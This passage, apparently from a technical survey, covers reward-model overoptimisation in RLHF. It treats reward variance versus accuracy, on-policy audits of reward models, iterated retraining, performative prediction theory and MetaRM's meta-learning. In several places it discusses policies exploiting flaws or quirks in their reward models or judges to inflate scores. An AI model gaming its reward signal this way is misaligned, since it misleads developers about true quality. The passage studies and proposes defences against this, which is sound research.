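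| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the initial policy's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 100% on-policy training pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Reward model, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% |
| Reward model, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Reward model, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% |
| Reward model, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| Gold reward with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% |

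True quality improved much more slowly with the compressed gold reward than with the less accurate reward models. In the first couple of epochs, one of the learned reward models worked better than the gold reward. After one epoch, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with on-policy accuracy. The correlation was highest, at 0.94, with an average of variance and accuracy.

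These correlations come from only six reward models, the five learned ones and the compressed gold reward, which was designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so the negative correlation is not a general rule. Accuracy also matters more as training continues. With the learned reward models, true quality levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. In a separate test of four public reward models, training with the highest-variance model produced the largest increase in its own reward for every initial policy, but that model was inaccurate and true quality did not rise to match.

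The result also suggests another possible explanation for any gains from MetaRM, the meta-learning method that Dou and colleagues developed to widen the spread. Policies trained with it may be better because they learn faster, not because the reward model ranks their replies more accurately.

### Accurate judges that train worse policies

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested whether the more accurate of two judges also trains the better policy. The judges were generative reward models, which are language models that read two replies and write a verdict. The "thinking" judges wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, while the "answer-only" judges gave just the verdict.

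For a creative writing task, the researchers trained a gold evaluator with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 pairs of human-written Reddit stories, using readers' votes as labels. They used this evaluator to label other story pairs, then trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on those pairs. They then used each judge to train a policy. The policy wrote two new stories per prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and the training algorithm made the preferred story more likely.

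At every size, the thinking judges agreed with the gold evaluator more often than the answer-only judges did on a fixed set of human-written stories. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the answer-only judge reached a higher peak Elo rating, computed from wins and losses as judged by the gold evaluator. The advantage averaged 126 points, and the 95% interval was entirely above zero in five of the eight settings. Only the smallest policy did better with the thinking judge, peaking at 1,048 rather than 1,013.

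The same thing happened within a single training run. A thinking judge's static accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 steps to 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy.

The evidence that the winning policies wrote better stories is weaker. The gold evaluator is a learned model that agreed with readers' votes on only 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories. It is also an answer-only model from the same family as the judges, so it may share the answer-only judges' preferences. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best policy trained with an answer-only judge began with the same line.

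As a check, Raychev and colleagues had a different, much larger model compare stories from the two groups of policies. It picked the answer-only group's story in 42 of 80 comparisons, or 52.5%. The 95% interval, from 41.7% to 63.1%, includes 50%, so the result is compatible with no difference between the groups.

The two groups of judges were also trained with different methods, so the reasoning may not be what made the thinking judges worse. The study shows that static accuracy was a poor guide, but it doesn't show whether on-policy accuracy would have been a better one, because it lacks reliable figures for how often each judge agreed with the gold evaluator on the policies' own stories.

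### Checking against an answer key

On-policy labels are easy to get in mathematics because a program can compare every final answer with an answer key, as in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. The reward in that study was a judge's estimated probability that an answer was correct. The researchers had calibrated the judge on 1,024 answers from four other models and then frozen it, so the policy's answers were new to it.

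Calibration error was measured by sorting the answers into ten bins by estimated probability, comparing the average estimate in each bin with the share of correct answers, and averaging the differences. The first judge had an error of 0.074. A second judge, built on the same underlying model but using its ordinary next-word probabilities, had an error of 0.141.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee good ranking, since a judge that gave every answer the policy's average accuracy would have zero calibration error but couldn't rank the answers. Here the better judge also ranked well overall, with an AUROC of 0.956 against 0.943 for the second judge. But AUROC mostly compares answers to different problems, so a judge can do well partly by recognising which problems are easy. It can therefore overstate how well a judge ranks answers to the same problem, which are the comparisons the policy learns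 from. In groups with one correct answer out of eight, the better judge ranked that answer highest 59.3% of the time, compared with 12.5% expected by chance.

Calibration was worse when the researchers trained only on problems that the initial policy mostly failed. The judge gave answers an average 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were. Its AUROC was still 0.89, so it could often tell right answers from wrong ones.

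These findings are encouraging, but they come from one small policy, one run per reward and one subject, and the company that built the judge conducted the study. They do not contradict the results on creative writing, because the correctness of a final answer is a much more stable criterion than which of two stories is better, and because the judge was much larger than the policy, with 27 billion parameters compared with 1.7 billion.

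### How to audit a reward model on current outputs

Most tasks have no answer key, so people have to label the pairs. A workable audit has five steps:

1. Draw 1,000 prompts at random from those used to train the policy. Sample two replies to each from the current policy, with the same settings as in training. One pair per prompt keeps the pairs roughly independent.
2. Keep every pair, whatever its scores. Choosing the highest- and lowest-scoring replies from a larger group would usually make the task easier and the accuracy look better.
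3. Show the replies to annotators in random order without their scores, and let them declare a tie. Ask a second annotator to label a few hundred of the pairs independently.
4. Calculate the reward model's accuracy on the pairs without ties, and report the share of ties separately.
5. Do the same with replies from the supervised model, using the same prompts and annotators. This gives a baseline.

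For an observed accuracy $p$ on $n$ pairs, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Suppose there are no ties and the reward model agrees with the annotators on 700 of the 1,000 pairs. The 95% margin of error is $1.96\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/1000} = 0.028$, so the model's accuracy is probably between 67.2% and 72.8%. With only 80 pairs, the margin would be 10 percentage points.

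Detecting a decline takes more labels, because the baseline is uncertain too. If accuracy was 75% on the supervised model's replies and is now 70%, the margin on the difference is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{1000} + \frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{1000}} = 0.039$$

The true decline is therefore probably between 1.1 and 8.9 points. With 400 pairs in each sample, the margin would be 6.2 points, so the apparent decline could be chance. An audit with 1,000 pairs from each policy needs 2,000 labels plus the second opinions, which is a small number compared with the 33,000 prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model.

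The second opinions are there because accuracy can fall even if the reward model is no worse. As replies become more alike, annotators make more mistakes in choosing between them. Suppose that each annotator errs independently at the same rate on every pair, and that two annotators agree with each other on a share $g$ of pairs. If the reward model agrees with one annotator on a share $m$, its accuracy against the correct labels is

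$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{m - \frac{1}{2}}{\sqrt{2g-1}}$$

If $m$ falls from 68% to 62% while $g$ falls from 68% to 58%, the formula gives a reward model accuracy of 80% both times, so the whole decline in $m$ comes from the annotators. The correction is only approximate because, in practice, mistakes cluster on the hardest pairs. Still, a fall in agreement between annotators is a good reason not to blame the reward model straight away.

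A random sample can also miss rare errors that further training would make common. If one reply in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the reward model, there is an 82% chance that the 2,000 replies from the current policy include no examples. Scoring replies is much cheaper than labelling them, so the developers can score another 100,000 and have annotators compare each of the top 100 with a random reply to the same prompt. About ten of the 100,000 would exploit the flaw, and they would be among the top 100 if the reward model overrates them badly enough.

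## Retraining the scorer on newly labelled outputs

If a reward model has become unreliable on the policy's current replies, the most direct remedy is to label some of those replies and train on them. Doing this repeatedly is called iterated RLHF. Each round has five steps:

1. Sample pairs of replies from the current policy.
2. Have annotators, or a gold reward model, pick the better reply in each pair.
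3. Combine the new pairs with some or all of the old ones.
4. Train a new reward model on the combined data.
5. Train the policy against the new reward model, starting from either the supervised model or the latest policy.

A second round of labels can improve the reward model in the length example, where an answer of length $L$ has a true value of $4L - L^2$. Suppose the first reward model learned from answers with lengths between 0.5 and 1.5 that longer is better, and the policy now writes answers with lengths between 3 and 4. Annotators pick the shorter answer in every new pair. A reward model of the form $aL + bL^2$ with a peak scores the longer of two answers higher if their lengths sum to less than twice the length at the peak, and the shorter one higher if they sum to more. The old pairs have sums of up to 3 and the new ones have sums of at least 6, so a model that fits both sets must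 have its peak between 1.5 and 3. If the next policy writes answers near the middle of that range, labels on those answers will narrow the range further, towards the true peak at 2.

A reward model trained only on the new pairs would learn that shorter is always better. The next policy would write very short answers, annotators would then prefer longer ones, and answer lengths could swing back and forth without settling at 2. Old labels can therefore remain useful after the policy has changed. They also protect against forgetting, the loss of accuracy on old data that can follow an update.

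According to Wolf and colleagues, Bai and colleagues were the first to use iterated RLHF, in a 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were poorly calibrated for high-scoring replies, and attributed this to a lack of training data in that range. An improved policy can supply the missing data because more of its replies earn high scores.

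### What four rounds of retraining achieved

Wolf and colleagues ran the first systematic study of overoptimisation in iterated RLHF. Their policy had 410 million parameters. In each round, the 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of replies to 1,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a new reward model from the same starting checkpoint. They ran four rounds with eight random seeds, except for one configuration that had only four seeds. They varied three choices:

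| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | All rounds, the latest round, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds | All rounds worked best |
| Reward signal | Latest reward model, average or lowest score from all reward models so far, or one model with averaged parameters | Little difference with 70 million parameters. With 160 million, the average and lowest scores came close to the results from training on all pairs |
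| Policy's starting point | Supervised model, latest policy, or a blend of the latest policy and its own starting point | The supervised model was safest |

In the first round, the average gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. When the policy restarted from the supervised model each round, the fourth-round score stayed positive even at high divergence, regardless of which pairs the reward model was trained on. Training the reward model on all pairs gave the highest gold scores, especially at divergences between 50 and 200.

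A wider spread of scores is unlikely to explain these gains, because it would not by itself produce better replies at the same KL divergence.

Keeping all pairs may have worked better partly because it provided more labels. By the fourth round, this method had 4,000 pairs, while the other two still had 1,000. Gao and colleagues had found that reward models were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and only the runs that kept everything reached that number. But newer labels also helped when the number of labels stayed the same. The reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 pairs gave much better results in round four than the first-round model, which also had 1,000 pairs. This is the clearest evidence that the source of the labels matters, although it comes from the configuration with four seeds. Measuring how much of the best method's gain came from resampling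 would require a reward model trained on 4,000 pairs from the supervised model.

Retraining the reward model did not repair a damaged policy. When each round continued from the latest policy, the average gold score never rose above zero in rounds three and four. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of entropy, meaning the policy's replies had become too uniform. Even a perfect reward model can't reinforce a good reply that the policy no longer writes. Blending the latest policy with its starting point led to steady improvement on average, but the worst runs did not recover.

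Restarting from the supervised model avoids this problem but discards the previous round's progress. The reward model must also rank the supervised model's replies again, and then every kind of reply the policy produces as it trains. Pairs from all rounds cover more of these replies, which may be another reason keeping them worked best.

For most methods, gains diminished after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth under every combination. The policy and reward models were small and a gold model provided the labels, so the number of useful rounds may differ for a large model with human annotators.

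### Labels that still work on new replies

A preference label applies only to the two replies that an annotator compared, whereas an answer key or software test can grade any reply to its task, including replies from later policies. Developers who have answer keys or tests can therefore update the reward model throughout training without asking annotators for more labels.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, did this for agents that use a computer or play text-based games. A program checks whether the agent completed its task and returns an outcome $O$ of 1 or −1. The reward model, which is a language model, judges each of the agent's steps three times, and each verdict $S_j$ is also 1 or −1. The policy's reward for a step is

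$$R = O + \frac{\lambda}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3} S_j$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the verdicts. The reward model learns at the same time. Verdict $j$ earns a reward of $R \times S_j$, and training makes a verdict more likely if it earned more than the others on the same step.

Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and two of the three verdicts are favourable. If the agent completed the task, $R = 1 + 1/3 = 4/3$, and training reinforces the favourable verdicts. If the agent failed, $R = -1 + 1/3 = -2/3$, and training reinforces the unfavourable one. Training therefore reinforces the verdicts that match the checked outcome. With $\lambda = 4$, however, the failed attempt gives $R = -1 + 4/3 = 1/3$, so training reinforces the favourable verdicts despite the failure. The reward model is then learning partly from pseudo-labels, which are its own verdicts.

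In the text games, raising $\lambda$ from 1/4 to 4 in the reward model's training increased its accuracy on individual steps from 51.8% to 57.4%, but reduced its accuracy at predicting outcomes from 62.5% to 60.2%. The reference labels for individual steps came from a stronger language model, so only the accuracy on outcomes is measured against checked facts.

Updating the reward model alongside the policy had modest benefits:

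| Task | Reward model's accuracy on outcomes, fixed → updated | Agent's success rate with each |
|---|---|---|
| Computer use | 55.2% → 57.6% | 48.3% → 49.6% |
| Text games | 59.6% → 61.1% | 51.1% → 55.6% |

Both measures improved further when the researchers also adjusted the difficulty of the tasks. If an agent always fails or always succeeds, the reward model is trained on only one kind of outcome and can't learn to distinguish success from failure. The fixed reward model's reported accuracy is the same before and after the policy's training, so these figures evidently don't measure accuracy on the changing policy's own steps. They show that updating improved the reward model, but not that a fixed one got worse.

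*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of a decline. The researchers trained a generative reward model to critique two replies before picking one. With only two options, such a model can easily pick the right reply for a bad reason, and in leading models 20–30% of correct picks came with flawed critiques. The researchers therefore gave an extra reward to critiques that made the same main points as a human critique.

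Only some of their data included human critiques, so they trained a second model, which they call MetaRM, to predict the extra reward for the rest. Here the generative reward model is the generator and MetaRM is the scorer. This MetaRM is unrelated to the meta-learning method of the same name by Dou and colleagues.

At each training step, the researchers updated MetaRM on new machine-written critiques of the pairs that had a human critique, then used it to score critiques of the other pairs. Nobody had to write new labels, because one human critique can serve as the reference for any number of machine-written ones. The updated MetaRM stayed accurate throughout training, while a frozen version started out similarly accurate but gradually got worse.

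These reference labels are approximate. During training, a language model compared the human and machine critiques, and in a preliminary test it was right on 42 of 49 hand-labelled examples. The whole method lengthened each training step by 26% for a model with 7 billion parameters and by 17% for one with 32 billion.

Developers can also try to use labels from tasks with checkable answers to improve scoring on tasks without them, such as story writing. A language model that acts as its own critic can learn from its current answers to problems with known solutions, then compare stories it has written. This keeps the critic up to date with the policy, but it assumes that practice at spotting wrong answers also improves the model's judgement of stories. Testing that assumption still requires human labels on the stories.

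*CAFE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic needs to match the current policy. Its critic writes advice instead of giving scores, so the evidence about scorers is less direct. A single model searches for answers to questions and can ask for advice on its search so far. The same model then acts as the critic and gives that advice. Training alternated between the two roles for five rounds. To train the critic, the researchers paired advice from a successful search with advice from a similar search that failed.

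When agents and critics from different rounds were combined, each agent from rounds three to five did best with the critic from its own round. Replacing the original critic with the fifth-round critic raised the final agent's rate of exactly correct answers from 80.6% to 84.0%. The fifth-round critic was not always the best for earlier agents, so the gain wasn't simply due to a stronger critic. However, an agent and critic from the same round share all their parameters, which may partly explain why they work well together.

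### How many labels retraining needs

Most tasks still require new preference labels, so the cost of retraining depends on how much each label teaches. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared four ways to use up to 200,000 labels with a 9-billion-parameter policy:

- Offline RLHF collects every label on replies from the initial policy, then trains the reward model and the policy once.
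- Periodic RLHF trains a new reward model and policy after every 25,600 labels, using all the labels so far.
- Online RLHF updates both models after every 64 labels.
- Information-directed exploration is online RLHF that also chooses which pairs to label.

The last method samples 16 replies to each prompt. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model predict which reply in every pair the judge would prefer, and the algorithm selects the pair on which their predictions vary most for labelling. For a question about the sentiment of a comment, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

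Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline RLHF with 200,000 labels. It had updated its models about 300 times by 20,000 labels, when periodic RLHF would not yet have retrained once. Online and periodic RLHF also did better than offline RLHF.

Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold gain, where a million labels would achieve as much as a billion. They extrapolated this from fitted curves, and a billion labels is 5,000 times as many as they used for offline RLHF.

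With frequent updates, earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed. In these algorithms, the weight on each reply is its predicted chance of beating the other reply, minus one half. If the reward model gives one reply a 70% chance, the weights are 0.2 and −0.2. Asghari and colleagues add a small positive constant to both weights. A constant of 0.05, for example, would make them 0.25 and −0.15, so training would encourage the better reply more strongly than it discouraged the other. This prevented the collapse without a lower learning rate.

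The tenfold saving therefore comes from a combination of newer replies, better-chosen pairs and a more stable training method. The results are win rates, which don't measure how much more accurately the reward model ranked the policy's replies. A simulated judge based on Gemini 1.5 Pro both provided the labels and decided the win rates, so a policy that learned to exploit the judge's quirks would also raise its win rate.

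Pairs chosen because the reward model is uncertain about them can't also serve as a random audit sample, since they would usually make the model look less accurate than it is. Online updating also needs labels to arrive quickly. This is harder with human annotators than with a simulated judge, and often impossible in fraud detection, where the correct label may arrive long after the payment.

### When repeated retraining settles

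Each new reward model changes the policy, which in turn changes the data for the next reward model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses this kind of loop for any model whose predictions influence the data it later has to predict. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ the distribution of data that results from using the model, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ its loss on a data point $z$. Each round of retraining finds the best parameters for the data that the previous model produced:

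$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

A model is stable if retraining returns the same parameters. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable point under three assumptions:

- The data responds to the model with limited sensitivity. If the parameters change by a distance $d$, the distribution moves by at most $\varepsilon d$. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that data points must move to turn one distribution into the other.
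- The loss is strongly convex in the parameters. It curves upwards at least as much as a parabola with second derivative $\gamma > 0$, so it has a single minimum.
- The loss is jointly smooth. Its gradient with respect to the parameters changes by at most $B$ times the change in either the parameters or the data point.

The convergence condition is

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{B}$$

Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most $\varepsilon B/\gamma$, which is less than 1. Perdomo and colleagues also construct examples in which retraining never converges because one of the assumptions fails. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that convergence is not guaranteed without all three assumptions, though retraining may still converge in a particular case.

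In the simplest example, a model predicts a single number $\theta$, and the outcomes average $1 + e\theta$. Under squared error, the best prediction is the average outcome, so retraining gives $\theta_{t+1} = 1 + e\theta_t$. Here $\gamma$ and $B$ are equal and the sensitivity is $|e|$, so the condition becomes $|e| < 1$. The table starts from a prediction of 1 and also shows the results of training each round on equal amounts of data from every earlier round.

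| $e$ | Data used for retraining | Predictions in rounds 1 to 5 | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Latest round | 1, 1.50, 1.75, 1.88, 1.94 | Approaches 2 |
| 0.5 | All rounds | 1, 1.50, 1.63, 1.69, 1.73 | Approaches 2 more slowly |
| 1.2 | Latest round | 1, 2.20, 3.64, 5.37, 7.44 | Grows without limit |
| 1.2 | All rounds | 1, 2.20, 2.92, 3.45, 3.87 | Grows without limit, but more slowly |
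| −1.2 | Latest round | 1, −0.20, 1.24, −0.49, 1.59 | Swings more and more widely |
| −1.2 | All rounds | 1, −0.20, 0.52, 0.47, 0.46 | Approaches 0.45 |

With $e = 1.2$, there is a stable point at −5, but every retraining on the latest data moves the prediction further from it. Keeping old data stops the swings when $e = -1.2$, where each update overcorrects the last, but it can't stop the growth when $e = 1.2$, because the outcomes keep moving in the same direction as the prediction.

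The condition is easier to meet if only some of the data responds to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if at least a share $\alpha$ of the data is unaffected, $\varepsilon$ only has to be below $\gamma/((1-\alpha)B)$. In the example with $e = 1.2$, suppose that half of the outcomes average 1 whatever the prediction. The rule becomes $\theta_{t+1} = 1 + 0.6\theta_t$, and the predictions approach 2.5.

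Iterated RLHF generally violates the sensitivity assumption because, as Wolf and colleagues point out, a small change in the reward model can cause a large change in the policy that PPO produces. Suppose the supervised model writes two replies equally often, and retraining changes the first reply's score from 0.01 below the second's to 0.01 above it. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1, the first reply's share under the optimal policy rises from 47.5% to 52.5%. With a weight of 0.0001, which they used in their experiments, it rises from almost 0% to almost 100%. PPO normally stops well short of the optimal policy, but the calculation shows how a stronger KL penalty can make the loop more stable.

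Strong convexity is also unrealistic for reward models, because a neural network's loss is not generally convex in its parameters. Even with a linear reward model, the Bradley–Terry loss ignores any constant term, so it has no unique minimum unless developers add a penalty on the size of the parameters.

Labelling only a sample of the data makes the requirements stricter. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining then gets close to the stable point and stays there if $\varepsilon < \gamma/(2B)$, but the number of samples their proof needs grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. Developers therefore can't use the theory to work out how many rounds of RLHF will be enough. The flattening after three rounds in Wolf and colleagues' experiments might mean the loop was settling, but four rounds are too few to tell.

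### Why a stable model may not be the best one

A stable model has the lowest possible loss on the data it produces, but a different model might have an even lower loss on the data that it produces. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. A feature $X$ is 1 or −1. The model predicts that the probability of heads is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \theta X$, and the actual probability is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$. The stable value of $\theta$ is $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$, but the value with the lowest squared error on the data it produces is $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$.

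With $\mu = \varepsilon = 0.2$ and $X = 1$, the results are:

| Model | $\theta$ | Predicted chance of heads | Actual chance of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.250 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.1875 |
| Best | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The best model is overconfident, but its predictions make the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict, which outweighs the loss of calibration. Retraining would move the model back to the stable point, because each round fits it to the current coin as if the coin's bias were fixed, and so corrects the overconfidence.

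The two points are close together when the data responds only weakly. Perdomo and colleagues show that the points are at most $2K\varepsilon/\gamma$ apart if the loss is strongly convex and changes by at most $K$ per unit change in the data. It may also be possible to search for the best point directly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that, under an additional condition on how the data responds, the loss that includes this response is convex if $\varepsilon \le \gamma/(2B)$. A search then can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't the best point, but it has to account for how the data would change under models other than the current one.

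Low prediction error in a reward model also doesn't guarantee good replies. In the length example, if a strict KL penalty keeps every answer short, retraining will never change a reward model that always prefers the longer of two answers. Annotators will never see an answer of the best length unless developers also sample from a less restricted policy.

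## Meta-learning and its use on reward models

Every round of retraining needs labels for the policy's newest replies. Meta-learning is meant to reduce the number of labels needed by first training a model on many related tasks, so that it can learn a new one with a small update. Dou and colleagues developed MetaRM, which uses this idea to adapt a reward model without any new labels. This saves the cost of labeling, but it provides no information about which of the new replies are better.

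### How model-agnostic meta-learning works

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced the best-known algorithm, usually called MAML. It works with any model that learns by gradient descent. Each task $i$ has its own labelled examples and its own loss $\mathcal{L}_i$. MAML looks for starting parameters $\theta$ from which one or a few updates are enough for any of the tasks. A training step has three parts:

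1. Sample several tasks.
2. For each task, make an inner update on a few labelled examples, which gives the adapted parameters $\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)$.
3. Measure each adapted model's loss on fresh labelled examples from its task. Then make an outer update, which changes the starting parameters to reduce the total: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\,\nabla_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}_i(\theta_i')$.

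MAML discards the adapted parameters and keeps only the starting point. For a new task, developers run the inner update on a few of its labelled examples and use the resulting model.

A model with one parameter shows how this differs from ordinary training on all the tasks together. Suppose two tasks have the losses $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$ and $0.05(\theta-10)^2$. The best values of $\theta$ are 0 and 10, but the second loss is much flatter, so gradient descent is slower on it. With a step size of 1, a single update on the first task moves $\theta$ to 0 from any starting point. MAML therefore starts at 10, where the second task needs no update. Ordinary training minimises the sum of the two losses, which gives $\theta = 0.91$, and one update on the second task would then move $\theta$ only to 1.82.

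MAML's advantage depends on future tasks resembling the training tasks. If the next task has the loss $0.05(\theta+10)^2$, which is lowest at $\theta=-10$, one update from MAML's starting point leaves a loss of 16.2, compared with 4.8 from the ordinary starting point.

Finn and colleagues formalize the assumption by drawing training and test tasks from the same distribution. In one experiment, each task was to fit a sine wave with a different height and phase. Their network could fit a new wave from five points, and could infer one half of a wave from points in the other half. It had learned that the answer was always a sine wave, which would make it less accurate if the next task were to fit a straight line. In a harder test, the task was to sort images into five new classes after seeing one example of each. Their method, MAML, reached 48.7% accuracy, compared with 28.9% for a fine-tuning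 baseline.

The outer update is expensive because it has to differentiate through the inner one. By the chain rule, its gradient for one task is

$$\big(I - \alpha H_i\big)\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(\theta_i')$$

where $H_i$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $\mathcal{L}_i$ at $\theta$. Finn and colleagues also tried a first-order version that leaves out $H_i$ and applies $\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(\theta_i')$ directly to the starting parameters. It was about a third faster and almost as accurate (48.1% on the same image test). MetaRM uses the same shortcut.

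When a scorer faces drift, each earlier generator and its labelled outputs could serve as one task. This assumes that the next generator will differ from the earlier ones in much the same way that they differ from one another. That is plausible for newly released language models, which companies build in similar ways, but less so for a policy in RLHF, which may exploit the reward model with replies unlike anything earlier policies wrote.

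### Reward models for new languages

In *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, Lin, Son and colleagues (2026) applied MAML to reward models, treating each language as a task. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model on preference pairs in four Romance languages, then adapted it to a target language using only 100 labelled pairs. They used the adapted model to train a 270-million-parameter policy.

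Their comparisons separate the effect of meta-learning from that of having more data. The multitask baseline uses the same pairs in the same languages but sets the inner step size to zero, so it never practises adapting. The standard baseline uses only the target language. The table gives the share of prompts on which each policy beat the untrained model:

| Target language | MAML | Multitask | Standard |
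|---|---|---|---|
| French | 66.2% | 64.6% | 49.1% |
| Catalan | 63.3% | 63.0% | 50.0% |
| Romanian | 85.2% | 63.4% | 60.3% |
| Arabic | 76.9% | 59.3% | 50.7% |
| Slovak | 77.3% | 75.6% | 76.2% |
| Indonesian | 82.1% | 44.2% | 48.7% |

MAML added 38 percentage points over multitask training in Indonesian but almost nothing in Catalan. With more labels (12,000 or 40,000 French pairs), the multitask policy did better than the MAML policy.

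These win rates don't isolate the reward model's effect, because Lin and colleagues also used MAML in the policy's supervised fine-tuning. They also measured pairwise accuracy in Arabic, Slovak and Indonesian, and the MAML reward models ranked held-out pairs more accurately than the standard ones throughout adaptation. In Slovak, however, the resulting policy had an advantage of only about one point. Another reward model determined the win rates. It was trained on far more labels than the reward models used to train the policies, but it had the same architecture and may have shared some of their errors.

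The study also helps to define what it means for tasks to be similar. For a linear reward model, Lin and colleagues prove a bound on how far the algorithm's starting point is from the ideal one. The bound grows with $\sigma$, which limits how much the gradient of the loss varies between tasks:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\big\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\phi) - \nabla\mathcal{L}(\phi;\tau)\big\|^2\Big] \le \sigma^2$$

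Here $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters, $\tau$ is a task, and $\nabla\mathcal{L}(\phi)$ is the average gradient over tasks. Two unrelated languages can have similar gradients if people prefer the same kinds of answers in both. This is consistent with an experiment using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In that experiment, policies adapted to French did about as well after meta-training on Vietnamese, Indonesian, Arabic and Hindi as after meta-training on Romance languages.

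A change of language is a much milder shift than the one a policy causes by exploiting its reward model. The method also needs labels from the target, though 100 can be enough.

### How MetaRM works

MetaRM starts from the shrinking spread of scores that Dou and colleagues observed during PPO, and tries to restore it. Each training step uses a batch of the original labelled pairs and a batch of unlabelled replies from the latest policy, with $k$ replies $s_1, \dots, s_k$ to each prompt $x$. The algorithm then has four steps:

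1. Score the unlabelled replies with the current parameters $\theta$, and calculate how far apart the scores are:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{2}{k^2}\sum_{i<j} \sigma\big(|r_\theta(x,s_i) - r_\theta(x,s_j)|\big)$$

2. Take a step that increases $J$, which gives temporary parameters $\theta' = \theta + \eta\nabla J(\theta)$.
3. Calculate the ordinary preference loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the labelled pairs, and its gradient, at $\theta'$.
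4. Apply that gradient to the original parameters, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta')$, and discard $\theta'$.

With two replies, $J$ is 0.25 if their scores are equal and approaches 0.5 as the scores move apart. With five replies, as in the experiments, $J$ ranges from 0.4 to 0.8. If $\eta$ is zero, the second step does nothing and MetaRM becomes ordinary training on the original pairs.

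The absolute value in $J$ removes all information about which reply is better. If the reward model scores a bad reply 0.1 above a good one, increasing $J$ pushes the bad reply further ahead. The temporary step therefore reinforces the model's current ranking, whether or not that ranking is correct.

This is the most important difference from MAML, whose inner update uses labels from the new task and so moves the model towards the right answers. The methods also differ after training. MAML prepares a model for an inner update and then carries out that update on the new task. MetaRM's algorithm ends with an update to the original parameters, and PPO uses the reward model without a final step to increase $J$. MetaRM's training therefore favours parameters that would rank the labelled pairs well after a step that the finished model never takes.

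### Which labelled pairs get more weight

Dou and colleagues argue that MetaRM learns more from labelled pairs that also help it separate the new, unlabelled replies. They say a pair gets a larger gradient if lowering its loss and widening the gaps between the new replies' scores require similar changes to the parameters, and a smaller gradient if those changes conflict.

This can be checked by expanding the gradient. Let $g = \nabla J(\theta)$, and let $H$ be the Hessian of the preference loss. For a small $\eta$,

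$$\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta + \eta g) \approx \nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \eta H g$$

The effect of the extra term is easiest to see in a linear reward model, where a reply's score is $\theta$ multiplied by a vector of its features. Let $d$ be the features of the preferred reply minus those of the other. The loss on the pair is $-\log\sigma(\theta\cdot d)$, and its gradient is $-\sigma(-\theta\cdot d)\,d$. The factor $\sigma(-\theta\cdot d)$ is the pair's weight, and it equals the probability that the model gives to the wrong reply. The temporary step changes the score gap from $\theta\cdot d$ to $\theta\cdot d + \eta\, g\cdot d$, so the weight becomes

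$$\sigma(-\theta\cdot d - \eta\, g\cdot d) \approx \sigma(-\theta\cdot d) - \eta\,\sigma(\theta\cdot d)\,\sigma(-\theta\cdot d)\; g\cdot d$$

When widening the unlabelled gaps also helps the model rank the labelled pair, $g\cdot d$ is positive. The weight then goes down, contrary to the paper's claim. Intuitively, the temporary step has already improved the ranking of that pair, so less of its loss remains to be corrected.

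The mistake seems to come from expanding the loss instead of its gradient. Dou and colleagues write

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta') \approx \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)\cdot\nabla J(\theta)$$

and reason that agreement between the two aims makes the dot product larger, and the gradient with it. But lowering the loss means moving along $-\nabla\mathcal{L}$, so agreement makes the dot product negative. The size of a term in a loss also doesn't determine the size of its gradient.

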